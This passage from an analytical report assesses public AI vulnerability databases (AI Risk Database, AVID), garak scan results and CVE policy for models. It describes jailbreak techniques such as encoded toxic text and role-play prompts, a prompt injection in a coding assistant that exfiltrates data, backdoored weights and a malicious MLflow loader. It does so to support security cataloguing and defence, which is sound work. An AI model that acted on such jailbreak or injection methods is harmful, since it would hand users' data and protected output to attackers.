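A single grade for each model remains an attractive idea. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) republished an introduction to RiskRubric, a newer service that grades models on six security-related "pillars" and puts the results on a one-page report card.

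### The first findings

At the launch, Robust Intelligence reported that half of the image classifiers it tested failed 38% of the simple transformations, such as a flip, a blur or a change in contrast, and half failed 40% of the attacks. It also reported that half of the text models failed 14% of "adversarial text transformations", which included look-alike letters, synonyms and typos.

These figures most likely mean that half of the tested models failed at least 38% of the transformations, not that half of all public image classifiers are broken. Kathikar and colleagues found only 3,220 computer vision models among their 110,000, and image classifiers are just one type of computer vision model. The image results therefore probably came from a few thousand models at most, a small share of the database.

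An attack succeeds more often when it can make more queries or bigger changes to the image. Robust Intelligence didn't publish these limits alongside the 40% attack figure, so nobody can compare it with results from another test. The figure does show that many public classifiers gave wrong answers under attacks that needed no access to their weights.

The company also pointed out that three image classifiers with over 250,000 downloads each were in the 36th percentile or lower for overall risk. Popular models can therefore score poorly, but these three examples don't show that popular models are worse than others, since about 36% of all models fall in that range on a percentile scale.

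#### Risky code that turned out to be harmless

File scanning found dozens of repositories with calls that can be dangerous, including `os.system`, `popen` and `webbrowser.open`. The function `eval` appeared 54 times in YAML files alone. Every case Robust Intelligence had found by then appeared to be benign. The YAML files used `eval` for arithmetic, and the other files were demonstrations or research, some of it by the company itself.

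The company deserves credit for reporting this, since it sold protection against such files. The result fits later evidence that malicious models are rare. At the rate the MalHug scanner found in 2024, a collection of 170,000 models would contain about 22 malicious ones. Robust Intelligence may have missed some, or attackers may have been less active a year earlier.

A developer who looked up one of these models would still have had to work out what the call did, unless somebody had written a report explaining it.

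### Opening the code

On 9 August 2023 Robust Intelligence released an improved version of the database's code on GitHub, in partnership with MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE programme. MITRE (2023) said the long-term plan was to host the database alongside ATLAS, its public catalogue of techniques attackers use against AI systems. A team from Robust Intelligence, MITRE and Indiana University demonstrated the database that week at Black Hat, a large security conference.

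Hyrum Anderson, an engineer at Robust Intelligence who co-created the database, said, "We want this to be VirusTotal for AI" (Chickowski, *AI Risk Database Tackles AI Supply Chain Risks*). He had made the same comparison when he announced the database in March, in a talk on the risks of chatbots and other AI systems (Anderson, 2023, *AI Insecurity*).

VirusTotal is a website where anyone can upload a suspicious file and have dozens of antivirus products check it. It became useful because many security companies contribute their scanners and many people submit files. Security teams also connect their own software to VirusTotal to check files automatically.

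The company behind the AI Risk Database invited others to contribute automated results, but the scores at launch came from its own platform and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The site's terms barred users from accessing it with automated tools and from using its content commercially without permission. Employees of a business could look up models by hand, but the business needed the company's agreement before its build system could check every model it downloaded.

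Opening the code partly solved this problem, because a business could now run its own copy. The README in MITRE's *AI Risk Database* repository describes the website, the server, the scanners and scripts for filling the database. It doesn't mention a download of the existing records. Someone who set up a private copy would apparently have to scan the models again, and wouldn't see new reports filed on the public site.

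### Flaws in the code behind the models

Students at Indiana University's Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Lab tried to link models to the code used to train them and scan that code for known types of mistake. Hugging Face usually doesn't hold this code, which is often on GitHub, and a flaw in it could affect anyone who runs it. According to the university's Kelley School of Business, which the lab is part of, a gift from Robust Intelligence supported the work and the results went into the database. Anderson was also one of the researchers, so this wasn't an outside check on the database.

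Kathikar and colleagues began by looking for the code behind their 110,000 models. They searched the model cards for links to GitHub and found them on only 9,562, or 9%. Anyone who wants to inspect the code behind the other 91% first has to work out where it is.

They then ran three static scanners, Bandit, Flawfinder and Semgrep, on 29,168 GitHub repositories. The scanners produced 5,916,698 warnings, but many may be duplicates, because 28,067 of the repositories were forks, which are copies that other users had made of Hugging Face's own code. The scanners report a flaw in a copied file once for every copy.

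Lazarine and colleagues later enlarged the study. Their results show where the warnings came from:

| Repositories scanned | Number | Warnings | Warnings per repository | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's own | 111 | 1,915 | 17 | 689 |
| Forks of Hugging Face's own | 28,067 | 5,834,884 | 208 | 537,815 |
| Found by searching for "huggingface" | 990 | 79,899 | 81 | 5,987 |
| Linked from model cards | 6,554 | 510,346 | 78 | 32,640 |
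| Linked from research papers | 3,393 | 324,695 | 96 | 47,842 |
| **Total** | **39,115** | **6,751,739** | **173** | **624,973** |

The forks account for 86% of the warnings. The repositories that model cards link to, which are the most informative about public models, account for less than 8%. The first study didn't include these linked repositories as a group, so its headline figure of nearly six million provides very little information about the models themselves.

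The forks differ from the originals, though. The scanners reported only 130 low-severity warnings for Hugging Face's 111 repositories. Even if every fork had all 130, the total for the forks would be about 3.6 million, but the scanners reported 4.8 million. Researchers at Indiana University suggest that people who copy a repository often keep flaws that the original has since fixed, or add new ones. Both are plausible, since a fork doesn't update automatically. The researchers may also have scanned the two groups differently.

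#### What the warnings mean

A static scanner matches patterns in code, and many matches are harmless. The most common warning was for using pickle, with more than 660,000 cases. The scanner flags any program that loads a pickle file, even if it loads only files its owner made. Hugging Face's transformers library had 516 such warnings, and any fork could inherit them.

The next most common warning, with about 255,000 instances, was for not pinning memory automatically in PyTorch. The researchers say this can let unauthorized people reach data. But programmers pin memory mainly to move data to a graphics chip faster, so probably few of these warnings mark a security flaw.

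Across the whole enlarged study, 83% of the warnings were low severity. Nobody confirmed how many of the rest an attacker could exploit.

A real flaw in the training code, such as a script that loads data unsafely, may not affect someone who downloads only the model's weights, because they never run that code. The flaw matters to people who retrain the model with the same code or include part of it in a product. A useful report would specify which of these cases applies and identify the file and code version, because the owner may have fixed the flaw since the scan.

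The university hoped the project would lead to a vulnerability summary for every model on Hugging Face, but this method couldn't provide that because it had links for only about one model in ten.

### The site in August 2026

MITRE now hosts the database on its own site, as the partners planned, but the legal pages, dated 19 April 2023, still name Robust Intelligence as the operator. Robust Intelligence's *Privacy Policy* (2023) makes the company responsible for reporters' personal data and gives the company's support address for questions.

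It is unclear when anyone last changed the code. MITRE's ATLAS page on GitHub showed a count of 16 repositories in August 2026 but didn't feature the database. In January 2025, the database's README still included instructions to install version 1 of Docker Compose, a tool for running several programs together, although Docker had stopped updating that version in mid-2023.

On 10 August 2026, the home page, MITRE's *Explore AI Supply Chain Risk with the AI Risk Database*, still described the database as "continuously updated with the latest models". The top report on the page concerned Falcon-40b-instruct, a language model that the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released in 2023. According to the report, a "hypothetical response" jailbreak, which asks for forbidden material as part of an imagined situation, could get around the model's safety training. The report had five upvotes.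 The reporter's username was drhyrum, which suggests that Hyrum Anderson wrote it himself.

The other four reports on the page came from Indiana University and were all titled "Vulnerabilities in Linked Code". One had one upvote and the others had none. If the page ranks reports by votes, as the order suggests, only two reports in the database had any votes. In that case, newer reports with no votes could exist without appearing on the page.

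The four models in the Indiana reports have names, such as sd-class-butterflies-32 and ppo-SnowballTarget, that match exercises in Hugging Face's free online courses. Thousands of students have uploaded models like these as homework, and hardly anyone is likely to build a product on one.

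## The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) and its failure reports

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) published its first entries in December 2022, three months before the AI Risk Database opened. Its entries describe particular failures, such as a model that gives biased answers or a chatbot that an attacker can trick into running code. It has never tried to score every model on a hub. Subho Majumdar, a machine-learning scientist, founded the project, which belongs to the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, an American non-profit. The first release had 13 vulnerabilities and five reports, and Majumdar promised in *Introducing AVID v0.1* that the database would grow quickly.

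### Vulnerabilities and reports

AVID has two layers, vulnerabilities and reports. A vulnerability is a general statement that something fails in a certain way, much like a CVE record. A report documents one instance of the failure, with evidence. AVID explains the difference with AVID-2022-V001, which covers gender bias in bert-base-uncased, a 2018 Google language model that fills in missing words in a sentence.

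Two tests, each with its own report, support the claim of bias. HONEST gives the model unfinished sentences about men and women, such as "The woman works as", and measures how often the model completes them with a hurtful word. WinoBias removes the pronoun from sentences about people in various professions and measures whether the model's choice of "he" or "she" follows stereotypes.

The table sets the vulnerability, as AVID (2022) published it, beside the WinoBias report, which AVID (2022) dated about six weeks earlier.

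| Field | Vulnerability AVID-2022-V001 | Report AVID-2022-R0003 |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Gender bias in sentence completion | Profession bias that reinforces gender stereotypes, measured on WinoBias |
| Links | Reports R0001 (HONEST) and R0003 (WinoBias) | The test, the model's page and the WinoBias data |
| Risk domain | Ethics | Ethics |
| Subcategory | E0101, group fairness | E0101, group fairness |
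| Lifecycle stage | L05, evaluation | L05, evaluation |
| Developer | Blank | Blank |
| Deployer | Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| Affected items | The model | The model and two test datasets |
| Class or type | Evaluation of a language model | Detection |
| Credits | Harry Saini (AVID) and Sasha Luccioni (Hugging Face) | The same two people |
| Date | 23 December 2022 | 9 November 2022 |

If someone tests the model a third way, AVID can add a report under the same vulnerability number. A developer who wants to use the model to sort job applications can read the general claim first, then check the evidence.

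The "type" field shows how strong that evidence is. AVID's *Base Classes* page defines four types, from weakest to strongest:

- an issue rests on one odd answer or a handful;
- an advisory rests on several incidents;
- a measurement gives a score on a dataset;
- a detection is a measurement that crosses a threshold or passes a statistical test.

Both reports on bert-base-uncased are detections. But the WinoBias entry shows neither the score nor the threshold, so readers have to follow the links to find out how biased the model is. The developer field is blank, although Google developed the model. AVID's documentation also misidentifies the second report as R0002, which is about a different model, xlm-roberta-base. These mistakes are small, but they concern V001, the example AVID uses to explain its system.

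### Security, ethics and performance

AVID's taxonomy can classify the same failure in two ways. The effect view, meant for auditors, groups failures by the kind of harm, under security, ethics or performance. The lifecycle view, meant for developers, groups them by the stage of work where the problem belongs. AVID's *Taxonomy Library* lists six stages: business understanding, data understanding, data preparation, model development, evaluation and deployment.

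Each of the three domains has numbered subcategories. Performance, for example, includes accuracy (P0204) and data drift (P0101), where the inputs a model receives gradually stop resembling its training data.

One failure can have several labels. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse. AVID's *Schema* page lists four labels for the incident: ingest poisoning (S0601), group fairness (E0101), toxicity (E0301) and deployment (L06). A security team might use only the first, which would leave out the toxic posts that the public saw.

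Security lists generally leave out bias and poor performance because a biased model can do harm without being attacked. AVID's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* page also counts unintentional failures as vulnerabilities, including demographic bias, incomplete or poor-quality datasets, and models that react too strongly to small changes in their input. AVID argues that developers build on models they didn't train, with little structured information about what might go wrong, and that a biased model can hurt a product's users even if nobody intended harm.

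NVIDIA argues that CVE identifiers should track separate weaknesses that somebody can fix, and that applying them to a model's normal behaviour dilutes the system. That is a reasonable objection to putting bias in the CVE list, but a weak one against AVID, which is a separate database with its own identifiers. However, AVID's breadth makes some of its entries harder to act on. A security team that sees a CVE alert can usually install a patch, but it can't install anything in response to V001 and has to decide whether the bias matters for its own product.

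### ATLAS and the AI Incident Database

Two other public catalogues overlap with AVID. MITRE's ATLAS covers attack techniques, with case studies, so it excludes failures that involve no attacker. The AI Incident Database collects harms from AI systems in use and is much bigger than AVID's list of vulnerabilities. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 109 incidents added between February and April 2026, including some older events that the editors had previously missed, which took the numbering to 1470.

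| | ATLAS | AI Incident Database | AVID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Ways to attack an AI system | Harmful events | Failures of a model, dataset or system |
| Needs an attacker? | Yes | No | No |
| Needs real-world harm? | No | Usually | No |
| Useful for | Planning a defence | Learning from past harm | Checking a particular model |

The AI Incident Database and AVID record gender bias differently. Incident 12 in the AI Incident Database covers bias in word embeddings, an older way of turning words into numbers. It names the organisations that allegedly developed and deployed the technology, as well as the groups harmed, women and minorities. AVID's V001 names a model that anyone can download and links to tests that anyone can repeat.

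In practice, AVID borrowed heavily from ATLAS and the AI Incident Database. On 23 March 2026, AVID's *Database* page listed 39 vulnerabilities. Judging by their titles, 16 match ATLAS case studies, such as an attack that got malware past the antivirus product Cylance. Another 17 are public incidents of the sort the AI Incident Database collects, including a security robot that drove into a fountain. Only six are language model failures that AVID documented itself, three about bias and three about ChatGPT. The Tay entry, AVID-2022-V013, was no longer on the list.

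### The 2026 rebuild

The OECD's catalogue of AI tools, in its *AI Vulnerability Database* entry, gives AVID's original plan, which was to release version 1 by the end of summer 2023. The large update came in early 2026 instead. Majumdar, in *What's New in AVID*, explains that AVID will now cover only general-purpose AI, meaning systems that people use for many different tasks. The new scope has four parts:

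- generative models with downloadable weights;
- models and assistants that people can only reach online, such as ChatGPT;
- developer tools and libraries;
- finished applications, including AI agents.

The older entries remain, with a note that they come from a time when AVID covered all machine learning.

The narrower scope leaves out many models on a hub. The popular sentiment classifier that Protect AI flagged probably wouldn't qualify, because it does one specific job. Datasets aren't among the four parts either. AVID's taxonomy still accommodates them, and its home page still included them in its mission in April 2026, so it is unclear whether AVID would accept a report about a poisoned dataset today.

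Majumdar's reason for the change is that many serious failures now occur in the software around a model. In one of the three examples, hostile text in the prompt could make GPT Academic, a tool for working with research papers, run an attacker's code. The other two are a file-access flaw in DB-GPT and a missing permission check in Lunary. All three already had CVE identifiers, so AVID's contribution was to collect them in one place.

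#### Where the 277 new reports came from

The update added 277 reports. The titles in the March list suggest this breakdown, which adds up to the right total, although Majumdar also names the testing tool Inspect as a source:

- 88 test results for one language model, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2, from the scanner garak;
- 66 jailbreaks and prompt injections from 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty for AI (a prompt injection is an instruction hidden in text that a model reads);
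- 58 CVE records for AI software, from a digest by the security company Mileva;
- 34 CVE records for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent;
- 26 findings that appear to come from the AI security company Mindgard, mostly about coding assistants;
- five from Wiz, a cloud security company, and The Browser Company, which makes the Dia browser.

Only about half of these describe how a model behaves. Most of the rest describe ordinary software flaws in products that use AI.

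#### Automatic import

AVID's Python package, avidtools, includes connectors that convert data from other sources into AVID records. One imports an NVD record by its CVE identifier, and another imports ATLAS case studies.

A third reads results from Inspect, an open-source testing framework from the UK government's AI institute. Majumdar and Raj explain in *AVID Announces the Inspect AI connector, contributes Bias Benchmarks* that it takes the model's details, the scores and the source of the test data from Inspect's log. It also standardises names, so that a company doesn't appear under several spellings. AVID contributed two bias tests to Inspect's public collection. BBQ asks questions that invite stereotypes about nine traits, such as age and religion, when the accompanying text doesn't contain the answer. BOLD has the model continue text about a group of people, then measures how toxic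 or negative the continuation is.

Majumdar's favorite tool drafts a report from a link. An AI agent reads the page and fills in AVID's long form, which almost all early contributors disliked completing themselves. A simpler 2023 version worked from a link to a research paper. The new tool should bring in more reports, but somebody still needs to check each draft against the original page, since a wrong version number or product name would make the entry useless to the people affected by the failure.

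#### More than one taxonomy

AVID originally required every record to fit its own categories. Those categories are now one option in a library that can also hold CVSS scores, ATLAS techniques or a company's private scheme. The library uses the label format of MISP, a system for sharing information about security threats. Each label gives the taxonomy, a broad category and a specific value. A bank could add a taxonomy based on its regulator's rules and attach the labels to existing records without rewriting them.

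Other tools have adopted AVID's categories too. According to Giskard's *AVID* documentation, its scanner labels its findings with them by default.

### How a garak scan becomes a record

Leon Derczynski created Garak, an open-source scanner for language models. Garak accounts for more AVID reports than all other sources combined. Each of its many probes is a set of prompts designed to cause one kind of failure, and a detector then checks each answer.

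One group of probes disguises toxic text in a code and asks the model to decode it. A filter that looks for offensive words won't recognise the coded version, so the model may print the text in full. Derczynski, Anderson and Majumdar, in *AVID Announces Integration with garak, a Vulnerability Scanner for LLMs*, describe how a user turns such a test into a report:

1. The user runs garak with the name of a model and the probes to try.
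2. Garak sends the prompts, checks the answers and saves everything in a log.
3. The user runs garak again on the log, and it writes a second file in AVID's format.
4. The user submits that file to AVID.

The conversion reduces the log to the average percentage of attempts the model passed on each probe, as garak's *report (AVID)* documentation explains. Each probe becomes a separate AVID report, so a full scan of one model produces 88 reports.

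#### What the failure rate means

The score in a garak report is the pass rate, although the text above it refers to counting failures. The failure rate is 100 minus the score. For example, AVID (2026) reports 52 passes in 58 attempts to make Kimi-K2 print control codes, which can disrupt a program that displays them. That is a score of 89.7 and a failure rate of 10.3%.

AVID's entry for text encoded in hexadecimal has the worst result of the larger tests in the table below. AVID found no failures with Base2048, a much rarer encoding. The table also includes a probe that AVID recorded after a single attempt, and one that asks the model to play a grandmother and recite Windows product keys.

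| Probe | What counts as a failure | Passed | Attempts | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnsiRaw | Printing control codes | 52 | 58 | 10.3% |
| InjectHex | Decoding toxic text from hexadecimal | 83 | 256 | 67.6% |
| InjectBase2048 | Decoding toxic text from Base2048 | 256 | 256 | 0% |
| ThreatenJSON | Giving only the requested data when threatened | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Win10 | Reciting product keys | 3 | 6 | 50% |

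A failure rate applies only to garak's prompts. Ordinary users rarely send abuse in hexadecimal, so the 67.6% rate doesn't measure how often their conversations go wrong. A single-attempt rate also understates the risk from a persistent attacker. If each attempt at the control-code attack has a 10.3% chance of success, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 20 times has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

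The number of attempts also affects how precisely a score reflects the true failure rate. Six failures in 58 attempts are consistent with a true rate of about 5% to 21%. One failure in one attempt gives almost no information about the true rate, but it produces the worst score AVID can show.

A model can pass a probe without being safe. Kimi-K2 may have passed the Base2048 test because it refused, or because it couldn't decode the text. A weak model that can't decode anything would get a perfect score on this whole group of probes, and a more capable model could score worse.

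Every score also depends on a detector that can be wrong. On the hexadecimal test, a second detector gave 85 passes instead of 83 for the same answers, a trivial difference.

The records list Together AI, which runs models for customers over the internet, as the deployer. Someone who downloads Kimi-K2 and compresses it, or gives it different instructions, could get other results.

Some of the imported text is wrong. The entry for the Windows test has a description, apparently copied from another probe, of an attempt to extract ethnic slurs. The control-code test is labeled "Supply Chain Compromise", although nobody tampered with the model or anything it depends on. A developer who searches AVID for tampered models would find this routine test of a model's output.

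### What the database contains

On 23 March 2026, AVID listed 740 reports. Sorting them by title gives these totals:

| Subject of the report | Reports |
|---|---|
| Model behaviour: garak tests | 511 |
| Model behaviour: jailbreaks and prompt injections from 0DIN | 66 |
| Model behaviour: Inspect tests | 30 |
| Model behaviour: other | 17 |
| Surrounding software | 116 |
| A malicious or backdoored weights file | 0 |
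| A faulty or poisoned dataset | 0 |
| **Total** | **740** |

So 84% of the reports concern how a model behaves in use, and none concerns anything malicious hidden in the weights file. The behaviour does come from the weights, but these reports describe general weaknesses of well-known models, such as complying with requests to decode toxic text, and don't identify a model that somebody has tampered with.

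The older vulnerabilities add little. AVID-2023-V013 covers backdoor attacks on models inside mobile apps, and AVID-2023-V003 covers the poisoning of VirusTotal with misleading malware samples, which could corrupt a classifier trained on them. Datasets appear in some reports, such as the one on WinoBias, but as test material rather than as the subject of the reported failure.

The 116 software reports are more useful to someone who loads downloaded models. They include the first of the Keras safe-mode flaws and four flaws in PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses. Two of the four let a malicious file get past the scanner, and the other two let a file crash it. But 93 of the 116 have a CVE number in their titles, so a developer who already follows CVE alerts would learn little from them.

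The 511 garak reports cover only six models: Kimi-K2, gpt-oss-20b, Mistral-Small-24B, gemma-3n, LFM2-24B and rnj-1. Mistral has 71 reports and the other five have 88 each. These counts reflect the number of probes run on each model, so Mistral's lower count doesn't mean it is safer. AVID defines a report as an occurrence of a failure, but a report like the one on Base2048 contains none.

Publishing passing results is still worthwhile, because a developer comparing two models needs both results. But AVID hasn't said which scores are bad enough to worry about. All five of its detections date from 2022, and every garak and Inspect report since then is a measurement, which includes a score but no assessment of whether that score is a problem.

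### No new vulnerabilities

In the same update, AVID stopped publishing new vulnerabilities and said it would file every new submission as a report. Majumdar says AVID made the change because the field has no widely accepted definition of an AI vulnerability, and AVID wants to work on one with other organisations. Until then, its working definition of a vulnerability is a failure that recurs.

Recording failures as reports rather than vulnerabilities has some advantages. A report that a model failed 173 of 256 attempts is true whatever people call the failure. Calling it a vulnerability implies that the model is defective and that its developer should fix it, which many developers would dispute. AVID can also add reports quickly, without debating whether each one describes a vulnerability, and group them later.

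For now, nobody is grouping these reports. All six models have a report on the hexadecimal test. Under the 2022 design, AVID could have linked the six reports to one vulnerability entry about models that decode disguised toxic text, and that entry could have shown developers which models had the problem and how badly. Today a developer has to find the six reports among 740 and compare them by hand. The general problem also has no number that anyone can cite.

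The rule also produces odd results for CVE records. AVID's earlier connector turned each record into an AVID vulnerability. The 93 reports with CVE numbers are now "advisories", which AVID defines as based on several incidents, even though a CVE record can describe a flaw that nobody has exploited. These are the least disputed vulnerabilities in the database, and a disagreement about bias and jailbreaks is a poor reason to stop calling them that.

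AVID could group its reports without settling whether the failures are defects. It could create an entry for each recurring failure and call it a "pattern" or another neutral term. AVID's working definition requires little more than that.

Majumdar gave no end date for the pause, which may have changed less than it appears to. AVID had already gone a long time without adding to this part of the database, and the newest vulnerability on the March 2026 list has a number from 2023.

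## Whether a model can have a CVE identifier

AVID stopped publishing vulnerabilities because people who work on AI can't agree on what counts as one. The CVE programme already has a definition, and many security tools rely on its identifiers, so assigning one to a harmful model could alert people who have never heard of AVID. The programme's rules don't exclude models, but they leave a lot to the judgement of whichever CNA gets the report.

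### The programme's test

The CVE definition of a vulnerability covers exploitable weaknesses that harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, as well as "conditions or behaviors" that let someone break a security policy, even an unwritten one. That wording could easily describe a model. The CVE Program also forbids CNAs from deciding a case solely on the type of technology, and gives AI as an example. Notes from a CVE Program (2024) workshop summarize this policy as "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!"

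Several other rules bear on models:

| Rule | Treatment | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.2 | Should not count | Behaviour with no effect on security |
| 4.1.6 | Should not count | Getting past "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw |
| 4.1.7 | Must not count | General-purpose malicious code |
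| 4.1.8 | May count | A product that somebody has modified to make it malicious, for instance by adding a backdoor |
| 4.2.18 | Must not get a number | Flaws that somebody put in deliberately for teaching or research |
| 4.4.3 | Should get a number | Cases that the CNA can't decide after an honest effort |

The last rule means that doubtful cases should get a number, so that people at least have a name for what they are discussing.

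### A loader that runs hidden code

Flaws in the software that loads models clearly qualify for a CVE identifier. HiddenLayer's *Arbitrary Code Execution via Attacker-Controlled loader_module* (2026) describes one in MLflow, an open-source platform for managing models. Each MLflow model includes a text file, MLmodel, that can name a Python module and the folder that contains it. When a user loads the model through MLflow's general-purpose loading function, MLflow puts that folder first among the places Python looks for code, then imports the module. Importing the module runs its code, so an attacker who supplies both files can take over the user's session before the model runs.

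The flaw is CVE-2026-79721. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-79721* (2026) reproduces the record, which contains the following:

| Detail | What the record gives |
|---|---|
| Product | mlflow |
| Affected versions | 0.0.1 onwards, with no upper limit |
| Type of weakness | CWE-829, running functionality from an untrusted source |
| Severity | 8.6 out of 10, on version 4.0 of CVSS |
| Assigned by | HiddenLayer |
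| Fixed version | None |
| Models that exploit the flaw | None |

The identifier helps people find the problem, because a scanner can look for mlflow in a project's list of packages, but it doesn't yet help them fix it. The record sets no upper limit on the affected versions, so a scanner that follows it would flag every release, including a repaired one, until HiddenLayer updates the entry. Until then, users can protect themselves only by refusing models from people they don't trust.

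HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products, found the flaw and, as a CNA, also published the record. The CVE programme allows this, but the advisory includes no response from MLflow's developers.

NVD's *CVE-2026-2651 Detail* describes a second MLflow flaw, a missing permission check that let one user of a server overwrite other users' models. An attacker could use it to replace a company's fraud-detection model with one that exploits the loader. When someone at the company loaded the model, the attacker's code would run. The two CVE records would describe the vulnerable software, but neither would name the replaced model or give its hash. The company would know to update MLflow but would have to work out for itself which stored models to distrust.

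#### Who is at fault for an unsafe format

A loader that runs the instructions in a pickle file is working as designed, so it isn't obvious which product has the flaw. Under CVE rule 4.2.14, each program that uses another product's feature unsafely gets its own CVE identifier if a safe way to use that feature exists. If no safe way exists, one identifier covers all the programs.

PyTorch's `weights_only` setting is a safe way to load many pickle files, at least in versions without the 2025 flaw. HiddenLayer lists separate identifiers for flair (CVE-2026-3071) and Keras (CVE-2025-49655), which both called PyTorch's loader with the setting off. Separate identifiers suit developers here because each library needs its own fix.

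A user's decision to turn off a safeguard should not count as a vulnerability if the setting is well documented, which rules out a CVE identifier for the ARTEX models' reliance on `trust_remote_code=True`. ChromaDB, a database for AI applications, did receive an identifier involving the same setting, because anyone with an ordinary account could make the server load a malicious Hugging Face model with the setting on. The risk therefore fell on someone other than the person who accepted it.

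### A malicious weights file

A CNA could defend either granting or refusing a CVE identifier for Mir2k's two models. The hidden program was a general-purpose password stealer, which must not count as a vulnerability. But Mir2k had attached it to working language models, and a product that somebody has made malicious may count. ARTEX's second model is an easier case, because it had no weights and was just malware with a model's name.

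A CVE identifier wouldn't have helped many of Mir2k's victims. Hugging Face disabled the models within three days of Düzgün's scan. If a CNA refuses a report or doesn't act on it within 72 hours, a Root has up to another 72 hours to get a different CNA to assign the identifier. Even within these limits, the record could have arrived after the models were disabled.

A CVE identifier could still have warned people who had already downloaded a copy, or who later found timdedid's model on Ollama's hub. A SHA-256 hash works better for them because it matches an identical file under any name. With or without a CVE identifier, they would need to delete the file and check the computer.

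### A model with a planted backdoor

A backdoored model is the best candidate for a CVE identifier. Suppose an attacker gets into a well-known developer's account and replaces a popular model's weights with a backdoored version. The product has a name, the bad versions are specific commits, and users can go back to an earlier commit. Rule 4.1.8 lets a CNA assign an identifier, which the developer, the hub and security companies could all use to refer to the incident. For many users, the CVE record might be the only warning, because a malware scanner wouldn't have found the backdoor.

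The record is less useful if the publisher planted the backdoor from the start, because users have no clean version to go back to. They can still learn from the record that they should stop using the model.

Some tampering would not qualify for a CVE identifier. *Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain*, from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose members include security vendors, warns that attackers can alter weights while an organisation stores or transfers them. If only one company's private copy is altered, nobody else has anything to fix, and CNAs should not assign CVE identifiers to products that were never public. The company needs to compare its copy's hash with the original's to detect the change.

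Research models with deliberate backdoors don't qualify either, which rules out most of the backdoored language models in the studies of triggers and scanners. For the rest, the main obstacle is giving a CNA reasonable evidence, such as a trigger that other people can test. The same reasoning could apply to a poisoned dataset if the CNA accepts a dataset as a product.

### A model that can be talked out of its safeguards

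Jailbreaks get past a model's safety training, which arguably belongs among the "inherently imperfect" defences of rule 4.1.6. If so, they should not count.

Until August 2026, the CVE Program made an exception to this rule for a product that "explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern" and then fails to do so. A model whose developer advertised that it always refused to write malware might have qualified. The current exceptions are for techniques that are fundamentally ineffective and for specific flaws in how a technique is implemented. A critic could argue that safety training is fundamentally ineffective because so many jailbreaks work, but that would apply to nearly every language model and so wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

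Prompt injection is harder to classify because the model may have access to private data or tools. Keller's *No CVE, no problem* reports that the CVE programme's AI working group distinguished early on between injections that only get past a filter and those that expose personal data or reach hidden functions. The first kind generally shouldn't get a CVE identifier, but the second can, because the result is a familiar kind of security flaw.

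In practice, this distinction is hard to see. In October 2025, HiddenLayer published two flaws in the coding assistant Windsurf on the same day. The first let the assistant's file tools reach outside the project folder, and it has a CVE identifier. The second let instructions hidden in a project file make the assistant send out private data. This seems like the kind of injection that qualifies for a CVE identifier, but HiddenLayer lists it only under its own number, SAI-ADV-2025-012.

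Some AI companies have decided which flaws in their own products can receive CVE identifiers. OpenAI (2025), a CVE Numbering Authority, excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses from its CVE policy and sends them to other reporting channels. It also generally doesn't assign identifiers to flaws on its servers, although the CVE programme allows records for services that exist only online. That choice is reasonable where OpenAI can repair the service and customers have nothing to install.

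A CVE identifier would be of little use for a downloaded model. The record for a typical jailbreak would list every copy as affected and give no fixed version. An application's developer can add filters or limit what the model can do, but needs to know how often the attack works. That rate appears in an AVID test report but usually not in a CVE record.

The usual practice of keeping a flaw secret until a patch is ready also fails when no patch is coming, because nobody knows when the secrecy should end. Participants at the workshop behind *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) discussed how "unpatchability" affects this practice. Several also thought that AI flaws attract so much attention that companies may prefer not to look for them.

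### How many CVEs concern AI

Maugeri (2025), in the AISec workshop paper *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, tried to measure how many AI-related vulnerabilities the CVE list already captures. The study covers about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025. Maugeri built a system of AI agents in which one agent proposes an answer and another criticises it (the actor-critic pattern). The system sorted each record into one of three groups: unrelated to AI, a traditional flaw in the AI supply chain, or an adversarial attack on AI. It then matched the adversarial records to a NIST taxonomy of attacks.

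Only about 2,010 of the records (1.57%) concerned AI. Of these, about 1,340 (1.05% of all records) were supply-chain flaws and about 670 (0.52%) were adversarial. More of the adversarial records appeared from 2024 onwards, but some of NIST's categories still had few records.

The abstract gives no error rates, and with so few AI records, even small errors could distort the counts. If the system wrongly marked 0.5% of the 126,000 unrelated records as adversarial, it would add about 630 false cases, nearly as many as the study's entire adversarial group. Maugeri recommends using more advanced language models and adding the full advisories, since CVE descriptions are often short. The split between supply-chain and adversarial cases is plausible, but the smaller, adversarial figure is only a rough estimate. It also isn't a count of models with CVE identifiers, because an adversarial attack can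 exploit a flaw in an application rather than in a model.

Security companies have published very different counts:

| Source | What they counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maugeri | AI-relevant CVEs | 2021–2025 | About 2,010 |
| Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, in *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* | AI-related CVEs | 2025 | 2,130 |
| Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025) | CVEs in AI frameworks and their implementations | 2024 | 4 |
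| The same Fluency Security article | The same | Part of 2025 | 13 |

Girnus and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro found more AI-related CVEs in one year than Maugeri found in the whole period. Either they used a broader definition or Maugeri's system missed many. Fluency Security's four cases from 2024 all involved prompt injection. That count is much too low for AI software as a whole, because HiddenLayer's advisory page alone has at least 19 CVE identifiers from 2024 for AI tools, including several for loading a malicious model. Claims that AI-related CVEs are rising or rare are hard to interpret without knowing the definition used.

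### NVIDIA's case against CVEs for models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that most proposed CVEs for models would be assigned to the wrong product. NVIDIA compares a model to a database in an SQL injection attack, where an application passes an attacker's text to the database as part of a command. The database executes the command as written, and the mistake is in the application that let the text through.

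NVIDIA would ask two questions before giving a model a number:

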